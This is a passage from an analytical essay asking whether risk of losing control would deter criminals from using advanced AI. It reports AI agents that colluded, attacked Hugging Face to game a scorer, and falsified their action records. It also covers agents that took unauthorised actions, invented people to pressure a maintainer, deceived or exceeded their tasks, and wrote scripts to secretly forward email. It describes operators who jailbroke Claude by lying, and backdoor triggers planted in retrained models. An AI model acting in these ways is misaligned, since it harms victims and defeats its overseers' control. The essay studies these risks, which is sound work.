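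A brain-like system would learn by reinforcement instead. It would try things, code called the reward function would score the results, and the system would come to want whatever had scored well. Watching people would teach it how they behave, but wouldn't make it want to do the same. Byrnes gives the example of seeing someone queue for ice cream. You learn that queuing leads to ice cream, but that gives you no reason to queue unless you already like ice cream. Similarly, a system that watched a gang's members take orders from their boss would learn how obedience works without coming to want to obey.

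The gang would have to write that wish into the reward function, and Byrnes says nobody knows how. Reinforcement learning tends to produce whatever behavior the code literally rewards. One program learned to pause a game of Tetris forever so it would never lose. If a gang rewarded its system whenever the balance on a screen went up, the system might learn to change the number on the screen. Punishing disobedience doesn't solve the problem, because the gang can only punish the disobedience it notices. The system can avoid punishment either by obeying or by not getting caught, and Byrnes expects it to learn the second.

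One way to reward good behaviour is to train a second model to recognise it and use that model's scores as the reward. Developers of language models do roughly this, but they train only lightly against the scores, often with a penalty that keeps the language model close to what it learned in pretraining. Byrnes thinks that a brain-like system would need much stronger training, because reinforcement has to build all of its abilities, and that such strong training would lead it to find and exploit the second model's mistakes.

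Even if a small group got the reward right, the system's aims could change later, because a brain-like system would keep learning as it worked and would think of new plans and new ways of looking at the world. Thorough tests in January might no longer apply to the system running in June. Byrnes argues that it would be difficult to use a weaker, trusted AI to monitor the system, since after six months on a project the stronger system's decisions would depend on knowledge that the weaker one didn't have.

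Byrnes has since extended the argument to language models. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he claims that, in practice, an AI can accomplish impressive things only by imitating people or by searching for actions that bring about the results it wants. He believes that imitation cannot carry an AI far beyond what people already know. He concludes that either language models will never become superintelligent, or developers will have to change them until they rely on that search, which makes them ruthless unless someone works out how to prevent it. He repeated in *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate* (June 2026) that superintelligence will probably be badly misaligned without new ideas.

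This assumes that reinforcement produces a system with coherent aims that it pursues consistently. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider the alternative that reinforcement produces a bundle of competing habits, each active in certain situations. They reply that any system worth calling AGI will be able to plan, and that a system able to plan will recognize that power is useful. The objection is even weaker against Byrnes's argument, because the system he describes is designed to plan. A bundle of habits might be less likely to take over the world, but it would hardly be easier for a small group to control.

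Byrnes does not think the problem is hopeless. People can be kind and follow social norms, and he suspects that the genes responsible are equivalent to a few dozen to a few hundred lines of readable code. Unlike evolution, programmers will be able to write the reward function directly. A gang could easily copy such code, even if it could never have discovered it. But code that made a system kind and respectful of norms would also give it a reason to refuse to rob people. The gang would have to rewrite the code to reward loyalty to the gang, and a small error in the rewrite could produce a system that was neither kind nor loyal.

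### Could obedience turn out to be easy?

Byrnes readily acknowledges that most people who work on alignment expect less trouble than he does. He can understand their optimism, including that of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, if he imagines that Anthropic's Claude models simply keep getting smarter while someone fixes their remaining oddities. The interviewer in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* sought him out after being surprised that the programming assistant Claude Code had become so capable while staying friendly and open to correction.

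The post *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, as saying that he doesn't expect developers to fail if solving alignment only means training away bad behaviour that is easy to detect. Byrnes would deny that this is all it means, because a system that was pretending to obey would show no bad behaviour to detect. The post itself is more concerned with carelessness, and argues that people could fail at an easy version of the problem if they didn't take the risk of extinction seriously. A gang seems even more likely than a company to fail in that way.

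*How hard a problem is alignment*, another essay from the same online community, estimates the difficulty in person-years of effort. It ranks AI safety above the steam engine but probably below the Apollo programme. Its author guesses that 10% to 20% of the work is done, and has become more hopeful over the past few years, mainly because some of the older worries don't apply to language models. This is encouraging for companies but less useful to a small group working alone, which couldn't supply even half the effort of the Apollo programme, although it can read what the companies publish.

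The obedience of language models might carry over to a new kind of system. A reader of Byrnes's 2026 post suggested that developers could add reinforcement learning to a language model and get a system that pursues goals, but humanlike ones, because it was built on imitation of humans. The long reply to *Foom & Doom 1* argues that developers could mix imitation into almost any type of AI, and would want to because it would give them useful results sooner. Byrnes thinks the influence of the human text would fade as the system kept learning from outcomes.

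Nobody can settle this by experiment yet because the system doesn't exist. The optimists' evidence comes from language models, which are too expensive for a gang to train. It supports the view that a gang could control a model that a company had already trained, but it is much weaker evidence about the cheap system that Byrnes thinks a gang might one day train for itself.

### Taking someone else's model

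A small group can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (its weights) are public, so anyone can run and retrain it. The group could also steal a closed model or buy a stolen copy. Byrnes expects the weights of a trained AGI to end up on the dark web eventually, so he doubts that the cost of training from scratch matters much in the long run.

Companies have good reasons to keep their best models closed. Kembery says that publishing a leading model for free would be financial suicide, or at least a large gift to competitors. Open-weight models therefore usually trail the best closed ones, though the gap changes with each release and depends on which abilities you compare. If the gap were one year when the first general AI appeared, a gang would have to wait about a year for an open one, unless it obtained a stolen model.

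The wait gives a bank an advantage if its defences run on newer AI than the thief's. But Byrnes argues that the risk of catastrophe depends mainly on what an AI can do, not on how it compares with other AIs. A system that can design a pandemic can still do so after better systems appear, and it remains dangerous unless someone uses the better ones to protect the world. He doubts that anyone would do this reliably, because powerful institutions have failed to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous.

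With the model, the gang gets the results of alignment research that it could never have done itself. The makers have trained the model to understand and carry out requests, and usually to refuse criminal ones. But a gang can retrain it with far less computing than the original training took. This makes sense if Byrnes is right that the later stages of training mostly strengthen some existing habits and weaken others, because the model already follows instructions and the gang only has to weaken its habit of refusing some of them.

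This can raise the gang's chance of control a great deal. In the earlier example of a theft worth 10, a gang that would die in an escape needed a chance of control above 0.91, and a gang that would only have to go into hiding needed 0.33. Suppose a gang puts its chance at 0.3 with a system it trained itself and at 0.95 with a retrained model from a company. It should leave its own system off in both cases, and it should use the company's model in both. (These numbers are as invented as the earlier ones.)

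A gang that uses a ready-made model also inherits its makers' mistakes. Byrnes points out that good behaviour that would last looks the same in training as good behaviour that would end at the first opportunity, so selecting for good behaviour strengthens both. If a company unknowingly released a model whose good behaviour wouldn't last, a gang would be even less likely to notice. Retraining could also do damage, since a gang that trains a model to ignore some rules may not be able to tell whether it still respects the rest. Byrnes thinks retraining an AGI carries much the same risks as training one from scratch. A ready-made model therefore weakens the deterrent most when its makers did their job well and the gang changes very little.

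### How much obedience does a crime need?

Misuse takes alignment only "to a certain necessary degree", as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung put it, so whether partial alignment is enough depends on the crime. If a system writes software exactly as asked but can't be trusted with money, a gang can use it to write the software and move the money themselves. A system that fails at one theft in ten would also be good enough for most thieves if failing only meant stealing nothing. But if failing meant that the system escaped, one in ten would be too many for a thief who expects the escape to kill him. A system that obeys only for a time is suitable for a quick theft, provided the gang finishes before the system stops obeying. But nobody may know when that will be, because until then it looks like a system that will always obey.

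Static alignment, meaning alignment to the goals the AI's owners have now, is enough when the gang can say in advance everything it will want. This can be true of a single theft, where the gang sets the amount to take and the time to stop. It can also be true of some kinds of extortion, since the gang can give an instruction like "restore the files if they pay" at the start. Murder also needs only static alignment, unless the gang makes peace with its rival after giving the order.

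A gang needs dynamic alignment for any project long enough to bring surprises. Dynamic alignment means that the AI keeps doing what its users want when they change their minds. Someone running a protection racket has to deal with new police officers, new rivals and shopkeepers who go bankrupt, and will want different things in March than in January. Someone trying to take over a country needs dynamic alignment most of all, because they can't write down in advance every order they will want to give over ten years in power.

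Static alignment can even make a system harder to control. If a capable system has the goals the gang had on Monday, it has a reason to stop the gang from changing those goals on Wednesday, because Monday's goals would then not be met. Byrnes links this kind of danger to systems that care only about final outcomes. He thinks an AI could also care about how it acts along the way, and wanting to do whatever the gang currently asks would be such a preference. But he expects the usual ways of writing reward functions to push a system towards caring only about final outcomes.

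A gang with its own brain-like system might lose even static alignment, since the system's aims could drift as it learned. By contrast, the publicly available language models that Byrnes described in 2025 did not permanently change their weights as they worked, and a user can type a new instruction when plans change. For short jobs, this gives a gang a rough form of dynamic alignment without any research. But anyone else who can type instructions into the gang's copy can also direct it, so a thief with a retrained model may be at greater risk from a disloyal partner than from the model.

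## Do people who use AI systems today keep control of them?

No criminal has a general AI yet, but criminals and spies already hand much of their work to less capable systems. These systems make mistakes, invent results and sometimes exceed their instructions. If these failures deterred people from using them, the effect should be visible by now.

### Spies and thieves

The best-documented case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labels GTG-1002. The group used AI agents, which are copies of a model that operate software and work through long tasks without new instructions at each step. It directed them to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions,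 chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful.

Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from studying a network to breaking into it, using stolen passwords to go further, and deciding which data to take. In one example, the agents worked for 1 to 4 hours and a person for 2 to 10 minutes. In another, the agents worked for 2 to 6 hours and a person for 5 to 20 minutes. Approving each important step is a way to control a system without aligning it, and it took these operators very little time.

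The operators misused a model that was aligned with somebody else and did not share their aims. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work, and the operators got round that by lying to it, claiming that they worked for security companies and were testing defences. Such lies may not work for long, because a system capable of planning and carrying out a large robbery alone would be more likely to notice that it was taking part in one.

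Criminals with far fewer resources than a state were already using AI in similar ways. The cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) include a large extortion operation and someone with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware written by an AI. In the intrusions Anthropic found that summer, people still directed the AI closely. But in most of the hacking cases in its 2026 report of the same name, which covers operations disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, AI agents carried out or coordinated the attack themselves.

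One of these cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. One of them collected login credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. The operators often didn't understand the systems they were stealing from. They gave the AI a general goal and left the details to it, which is fairly close to what the gang in the deterrence argument wants to do.

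Other operations also needed little supervision. A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, and its human operator stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about fifty, and parts of its operation ran while its owners were away. A single French-speaking activist took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns. Anthropic does not describe an agent acting against the person who ran it in any of these cases.

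### Did unreliability stop anyone?

The agents in the 2025 espionage campaign were not very reliable. According to Anthropic, Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. But the operators continued until Anthropic closed their accounts.

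A hacker can easily catch this kind of mistake, because a stolen password either opens the account or it doesn't. Several of the groups that Anthropic described in 2026 had made checking routine. The activist had agents vet findings from different AI models, the Chinese-speaking group told its agents to supply evidence, and a Russian-speaking extortionist had each finding tested again before it went into a report.

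In the formula from earlier, invented results reduce the gain and checking them adds to the cost, but neither changes what the thief loses if the system escapes. Suppose a perfectly accurate agent would bring in 10. If invented results reduce that to 6 and checking costs 1, the thief still nets 5.

Some thieves also charged their AI use to other people, so they could fail often without paying for it. Companies give their customers a key, a kind of password that lets a program use an AI model at the customer's expense. The activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. A ShinyHunters affiliate used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack others.

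Criminals also sought out the newest models rather than avoiding them for fear that they would be harder to control. The Russian-speaking extortionist attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. He tried more than a dozen routes and failed each time.

This evidence is biased because threat reports include only people who went ahead. Someone who tried an agent, found it useless and went back to ordinary fraud wouldn't appear in one. So the reports can't rule out that unreliability deters some people, but they do show that it didn't deter many others. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and that figure includes only the users one company caught.

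Many of those users may never have faced much of a control problem. The most common use was making tools for attacks, such as malware, and 67.3% of the accounts were used for this, according to *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary of the data by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. When a criminal asks for a program and then runs it personally, much as an honest programmer would, the AI may write a flawed program but has few chances to do anything else.

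The operators in these cases did lose control of their AI in one sense, because Anthropic cut off their access. Anyone who misuses a model on a company's computers can lose access whenever the company finds out. Buying access from other criminals is also risky. One group claimed to sell cheap access to Claude but supplied a different model, and stole its customers' login details while they used it. A criminal who ran an open-weight model on their own machine would avoid both problems.

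### The laboratories' own failures

AI developers have had more trouble controlling AI systems than criminals who use them to steal. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

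The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor to OpenAI's offices for six days. They found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others. Some agents ran experiments because the results would help the others, even though this would probably make them fail their own tasks.

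The trouble began with tasks that were impossible because of unintended flaws in the test. Agents given these tasks looked for another way to pass. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers, but they expected an automated scorer to check the record of their work and reject answers they hadn't obtained in the intended way. OpenAI wasn't running any such check, so the answers would have passed. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

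The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. When it began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them soon joined in. They wrote that the research would be useful to the others, and they were generally inclined to help their peers, so they could take part without wishing to harm OpenAI or Hugging Face.

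METR reports several limits to its investigation. It had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable" to read them. It couldn't run the main model involved. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove confidential details, although METR says it noted any important removals in the report. The investigators did not study how training produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

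The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a smaller problem later the same month. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real harm.

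Both GPT-5.6 Sol actions came from a single run. Mythos 5 therefore exceeded its task in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35, or 3%. We can't infer from these figures how often either model would do so in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. The runs also affected one another, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. AISI also can't be sure when the agents understood that their targets were real.

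According to AISI, the agents misbehaved because they were trying to finish the exercise. In some runs, faulty instructions led them to think they couldn't finish without going beyond the exercise. But some agents misbehaved even though they had what they needed to solve it properly. Nobody had told the agents to deceive people or specifically told them not to.

At the end of September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). In some tests Astra did not report its actions accurately, and it tended to go beyond its task without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Free Press Journal) adds that Astra did worse than the previous model in two safety evaluations, but it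 doesn't name them or give scores, so it is hard to know how large the difference was.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Astra had also become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", where a system stops before the job is done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

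More incidents followed in the autumn. AndreyEx's Russian-language account, *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, describes an experiment in which the research company Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and repeatedly told them never to give up. On 20 October, about 40 of them began probing the live website of the research group Epoch AI. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch couldn't confirm this.

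It is harder to say how common such behaviour is. After the Hugging Face attack, The Decoder reported that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. By late September, OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes, according to an Axios story quoted in Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026). The two counts probably use very different standards. Neither gives a rate, because nobody has published how many times agents worked without incident.

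### If a laboratory loses control, must a gang?

Even if OpenAI can't control its agents, a small group with less money and expertise might still control its own well enough to commit a crime. A laboratory has failed if an agent does something it had no permission to do, while a thief has failed only if the agent doesn't bring back the money or gets the thief caught. A model that continues without asking permission may be unfit for ChatGPT and still be useful to a burglar. A fraudster might also want an agent to invent people to fool a stranger, as the AISI agent did.

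Laboratories also run far more agents, so they see more rare failures. If one run in a thousand goes badly wrong, a laboratory that starts 20,000 runs should expect about 20 such failures, while a gang that starts 50 has only about a 5% chance of seeing one. The gang's 50 agents would also have no group of 1,200 agents to join. METR thinks that a single agent of similar ability, even a very long-lived one, could not have achieved some of what the 1,200 achieved together.

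The comparison is less favourable to the gang once we account for which models each side used. The misuse that Anthropic described in September 2026 involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not its Mythos or Fable models, except in one case where someone illicitly used a model's answers to train another. Mythos 5 caused nearly all the trouble at AISI. Criminals may have had few control problems partly because their models were less able to cause them. When they get a model like Mythos 5, it may behave the same way, and a general AI would be more capable still.

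A gang would also be slower to notice that something had gone wrong, and might first learn of its agent's other activities from the police. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI, the operator, detected unusual activity only on the 19th, according to the summary of OpenAI's findings in IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. AISI did better, shutting everything down within about an hour of the alarm, but its agents had been misbehaving for up to three days by then. OpenAI later paused some of its training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring. A gang may have nobody who could make such improvements.

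An AI agent that goes beyond its task could cause real trouble for a thief, who usually needs to avoid attention. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) describes Anthropic's October 2026 disclosure that its agents had filed a false murder tip with the Philadelphia police and submitted a federal form after being told not to. The incident was embarrassing for Anthropic, but an agent that contacted the police without being asked would be a bigger problem for a burglar.

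Even so, the risk may not deter anyone. Suppose a gang's agent exceeds its task in one run in five, about as often as Mythos 5 did at AISI, and that this always ruins the theft and sends the gang into hiding. With the earlier values of 10 for a successful theft and 5 for the trouble of hiding, the expected result is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7, so the gang should go ahead. If the gang instead expected the failure to kill them, at a loss of 100, the result would be −12, and the risk should deter them.

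For now, thieves have little reason to expect more than an inconvenience, though this could change. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet, and that the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. He was warning about the laboratories, but such a takeover would also threaten thieves who depend on the internet for their income.

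### When the operator is the victim

A thief should worry most about a system that acts against its own operator. The OpenAI agents did this to some extent. While trying to cheat on their test, they gained administrator access to the system that supplied them with software. OpenAI reported that they compromised more of its infrastructure after 13 July, but METR did not investigate that later activity. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, went further in a speech quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, saying that agents had taken over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure.

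The agents were trying to get a passing score, and they had to get through OpenAI's computers to reach the scorer. They had no apparent hostility toward OpenAI. A gang's agents could harm it in the same way without anything like a rebellion. If the gang told them to fill an account with money, one of them might find it easier to falsify the gang's own books, while still, in a sense, working on the task.

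About 7% of the agents in METR's dataset also falsified the record of what they were doing, using a technique that made it show one action while the agent carried out another. METR saw only small tests of the technique, and the agents' reasoning was about tricking the automated scorer, not people. This is still a worse problem for an operator than a false claim about a password, because the thief can try the password but may have no way to detect an action that the record conceals. Astra's inaccurate reports would cause a similar problem, since a gang that approves each step has to know what the steps are.

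On 18 November 2026, OpenAI disclosed the case that comes closest to an AI system betraying its users outright. One of its agents lost the context of its task in a reset, then wrote scripts that would secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. According to the Hindustan Times, it never ran the scripts or sent an email. OpenAI suspected, but wasn't certain, that the cause was training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. If so, training intended to protect users led the model to do something that looked very much like betraying them.

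Ordinary users have had milder problems. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*, citing Reuters, reports that Meta employees complained about the company's assistant, Muse, which had read one employee's private messages and reminded them to reply. Meta called these isolated incidents. NewCore, a company that sells security for AI agents, found that two of xAI's Grok Bot agents had tried and failed 31 times in five days to get into employees' accounts. One user had told one of the bots four times not to do anything unasked, and the next morning found it trying all of its past app connections. NewCore adds that Grok Bot denied what it had done.

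NewCore has an interest in making agents sound alarming, and an assistant that reminds its owner to answer a message isn't working against that owner. But a criminal has more to hide than most users. An assistant that searches its owner's private messages could put evidence of a crime on the computers of the company that runs it, where investigators might find it. A cautious thief could reduce this risk by using a separate machine for the AI, much as thieves already use separate phones.

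### Could a criminal's training make a system less loyal?

A criminal who retrains a model to make it more useful may change its behavior in ways they didn't intend. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes and not telling the user about them. The retrained model also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by giving malicious advice and saying that AIs should enslave people. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

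The name refers to how training on a narrow task changes a model's behavior much more broadly. The effect appeared in several models and was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model of the kind a gang might download. But the 20% figure comes from questions the researchers picked because they showed the effect, and the rate was lower on a wider set. The same model could give a malicious answer to a question on one attempt and a normal answer on the next.

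Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to teach a model a narrow task without making it behave worse elsewhere. They varied the training schedule, which controls how quickly the model learns at each stage. None of the schedules they tried produced a model that learned the task equally well but behaved clearly better elsewhere. A gang that noticed the problem therefore couldn't count on fixing it by adjusting its training settings.

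They also confirmed that, after the harmful training, some questions brought out much more bad behaviour than others. The model's internal activity on a question before that training helped to predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. A gang could in principle use this to find out where its retrained model was likely to go wrong, but it would need someone who can measure a model's internal activity, and people with that skill can usually find safer, better-paid work.

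It is less clear whether any of this would make a model disloyal to the gang. In the insecure code examples, the assistant harms its own user, while a gang would probably train on examples of an assistant that serves its user faithfully and harms someone else. Betley and colleagues found that the purpose behind the examples matters, since the wider misalignment did not appear when the user asked for the same insecure code for a computer security class. A model might similarly learn from the gang's examples to help its user with anything, which is what the gang wants.

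The same researchers also trained a model to comply with harmful requests. It complied more often than the model trained on insecure code but showed much less general malice. A gang that only wants to remove a model's refusals may therefore run a fairly small risk of losing control of it. The risk is likely to be greater if the gang trains the model to deceive, since the model may then deceive the gang as well as its targets. The experiments don't settle this, because they tested for general malice, not for loyalty to whoever trained the model.

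A gang could test its model before relying on it, and would probably notice if one answer in five were malicious. But Betley and colleagues also trained a version that became misaligned only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. Without the phrase the model seemed normal, so someone who didn't know it could test the model for weeks and find nothing. This matters most to a thief who buys a retrained model from another criminal, because the seller could have planted such a phrase to keep some control over the model without the thief's knowledge.

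## Has fear of losing control held back other weapons?

Governments and criminals have often used weapons that could hurt their own side. Poison gas drifted back over the soldiers who released it, disease infected the army that spread it, and malware (hostile software) aimed at one country reached the attackers' own country. If fear of losing control can stop people from using an AI system, it should have stopped at least some of these people too.

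A group that fears losing control of a weapon can abstain from using it, adapt the weapon or how it is used to make its own side safer, or use it recklessly, without doing much about the danger. The deterrence argument works only if the group abstains. Adaptation can even leave the victims worse off, because people use a weapon more when it is safer for them.

### Poison gas

The wind on the Western Front usually blew from the Allied trenches towards the German ones. Even so, the German army made the first major attack with lethal gas, releasing chlorine at Ypres, in Belgium, on 22 April 1915.

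German commanders saw the danger. Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria worried that the Allies would retaliate with gas, with the wind behind them. According to Jones, in *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War*, two senior commanders objected on moral and military grounds, but the chief of the general staff, Erich von Falkenhayn, decided to try gas anyway. Before the attack, shellfire hit some of the gas containers in the German trenches, and the gas killed three German soldiers and injured 50. After waiting two weeks for the right wind, the troops moved thousands of containers to another part of the line, where they had to postpone the attack twice more.

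Doubts about gas did lead to some restraint. According to the German official history, translated in Humphries and Maker's *The First Use of Poison Gas at Ypres, 1915* (2007), the high command kept gas out of its coming offensive in Galicia, on the Eastern Front, because it didn't want the timing to depend on such an unreliable weapon. The high command tested gas at Ypres instead, partly to hide the transfer of troops to the east. This was deterrence by denial, since the high command worried more about spoiling its offensive than about gassing its own men. Humphries and Maker warn that the official history is apologetic about the Ypres attack, so it may exaggerate the generals' reluctance.

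The gas caused panic at Ypres and the Germans took more than 1,800 prisoners, but they had too few reserves to follow up the attack. The British prepared gas for the Battle of Loos that September. On the morning of the attack, the officer in charge of the gas noted in his diary that the wind was almost calm and very unfavourable, but that the battle could not wait. The gas helped the infantry to advance in some places, but in others it lingered around the British trenches. Their own gas caused about 2,600 British casualties, though very few of these soldiers died, according to the National Army Museum in London. This was roughly one in twenty of the more than 50,000 casualties the army suffered in the whole battle.

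The British used the gas recklessly. They knew the wind was wrong, and their own soldiers bore much of the loss. But the commander of the attack, Douglas Haig, believed that without gas his men would have to advance on narrow fronts under concentrated fire, and that they should not attack without it. Like a gang that expects its rivals to wipe it out, he thought it was also dangerous to go without the weapon.

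After Loos, the British repaired the equipment that had leaked. Over the whole war they launched about 150 of the 220 gas-cloud attacks, while the Germans, who usually had the wind against them, launched about 50. In April 1916, near Hulluch in northern France, the wind blew the Germans' gas back over them. Incomplete figures for the fighting there give about 1,500 gas casualties on the German side and 1,260 on the British. Russia took more than a year to respond to German gas attacks with its own, and all the casualties in its second attack were Russian.

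The armies also began firing more of their gas in shells. As the Western Front Association's *The Rationale for and the Deployment of Poisonous Gas* explains, this freed them from having to wait for a favourable wind, which mattered most to the Germans. By the end of the war, gas shells made up about half of the artillery ammunition the German army was using. The danger to their own men had changed how armies used gas, and reducing that danger let them use far more of it.

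In the Second World War, the main powers in Europe stockpiled gas but did not use it against each other. Fear of the gas drifting back on them explains little of this, because they could now deliver it from a distance. The usual explanation is that each side expected the other to retaliate with gas. Japan did use chemical weapons in China, whose army had little ability to retaliate.

### Contagious disease

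Contagious disease should be the strongest case for the deterrence argument, since an epidemic can spread to the attacker's own side. States have used it very little. Cross and Carus, in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (2025), count only about two dozen countries with biological weapons programmes since the start of the 20th century, with at most ten active at once. Most programmes had fewer than 100 staff and never produced an effective weapon. Only Japan has used biological weapons on a large scale, in China during the Second World War.

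Japan's biological weapons harmed its own soldiers. Tsuneishi (2005), in *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army’s Biological Warfare Program*, describes a trial against Soviet troops in 1939 that probably made few of them ill but killed at least one Japanese soldier. The deadliest of the early attacks on Chinese cities, at Ningbo in 1940, killed 106 people, which Tsuneishi considers a military failure given the risk to the bombers. In 1942 Japan spread disease on a much larger scale during a campaign in Zhejiang province, and Japanese troops then advanced into an area their own side had attacked. More than 10,000 of them fell ill and more than 1,700 died.

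Those figures come from a Japanese medic whom American forces captured in 1944. He had seen the statistics at a headquarters in Nanjing and believed the true death toll was considerably higher, because officers tended to reduce unpleasant figures. Tsuneishi gives no estimate of how many Chinese people died in the campaign. The army does not seem to have foreseen its own losses. Tsuneishi thinks better communication among the troops could have prevented them.

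After the disaster at Zhejiang, the general staff lost all confidence in biological weapons. But the army kept working on them, looking for a method that would do more harm to the enemy and keep its own troops safe. Its scientists had one by the end of 1944 and were building up supplies for it in 1945, the year Japan surrendered.

Researchers disagree about why other states held back. Cross and Carus think the main reason is that biological weapons have little military use. They consider this more important than law and moral norms, because states readily sign treaties giving up weapons that seem useless. They also say that fear of unpredictable and uncontrollable effects has "long dissuaded" countries from pursuing biological weapons, and that COVID-19 has probably strengthened that fear.

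These two reasons are hard to separate, because the risk that a disease will infect your own troops also makes it less useful. Japan's biological weapons achieved too little at Ningbo (deterrence by denial) and harmed its own troops in Zhejiang (deterrence by consequences).

Bentley (2023) argues in *The Biological Weapons Taboo* that analysts who explain restraint by low military value, retaliation, or the risk of infecting the attacker's own side overlook the power of moral disgust at using disease as a weapon. She traces this disgust partly to contagion and to the belief that biological weapons kill indiscriminately. The lack of control therefore also matters in her account, but it restrains people through conscience instead of self-interest. That restraint would have little effect on a group that didn't share the disgust.

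Cross and Carus reject the idea that a taboo is the main restraint. They point out that even if the norms have weakened in recent years, the number of state programmes has not visibly risen. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because they also stress that governments hide these programmes, small ones are very hard to detect, and intelligence agencies have often been wrong about them.

President Nixon made the clearest official statement that loss of control mattered. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), he warned that biological warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. He therefore gave up biological weapons altogether. In the same speech, he promised only that the United States would never be the first to use chemical weapons, which left it free to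 keep them for retaliation.

That contrast suggests the risk of an epidemic affected the decision. But Nixon's ban also covered biological weapons that don't spread from person to person. The United States also already had nuclear weapons to do the same job, which made it easier to give up a weapon it couldn't control. Cross and Carus note that the United States, Britain and France all abandoned biological weapons in favour of nuclear ones for deterrence.

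The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons but secretly continued a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. There is no good evidence that it used these weapons on a battlefield, so fear of their effects may have prevented their use without preventing their development. That restraint protects people as long as nothing leaks, but in 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. With AI, the gap between developing a system and using it could be even smaller, because a system might escape while its makers were testing it.

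Cross and Carus do not expect this restraint to work on everyone. They think a deliberate pandemic would serve only the interests of an apocalyptic group. People often describe Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, as such a group.

### Malware that spread too far

Some malware copies itself from one computer to the next without further instructions, so it is the most similar of these weapons to an escaped AI. In 2017 two such programs, WannaCry and NotPetya, spread around the world within weeks of each other.

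NotPetya appeared in June 2017. It looked like ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, but Fortune (2018) describes it as a weapon because it essentially destroyed the data. According to CCDCOE's *NotPetya (2017)*, an entry in a legal reference work on cyberattacks, about 80% of the affected systems were in Ukraine. The attackers released it through tax software that many Ukrainian businesses used, so Ukraine was almost certainly the target. But it also reached companies such as the Danish shipping firm Maersk and the American drug maker Merck. EuRepoC (2023), a European database of cyber incidents, cites a White House estimate of more than $10 billion in damage.

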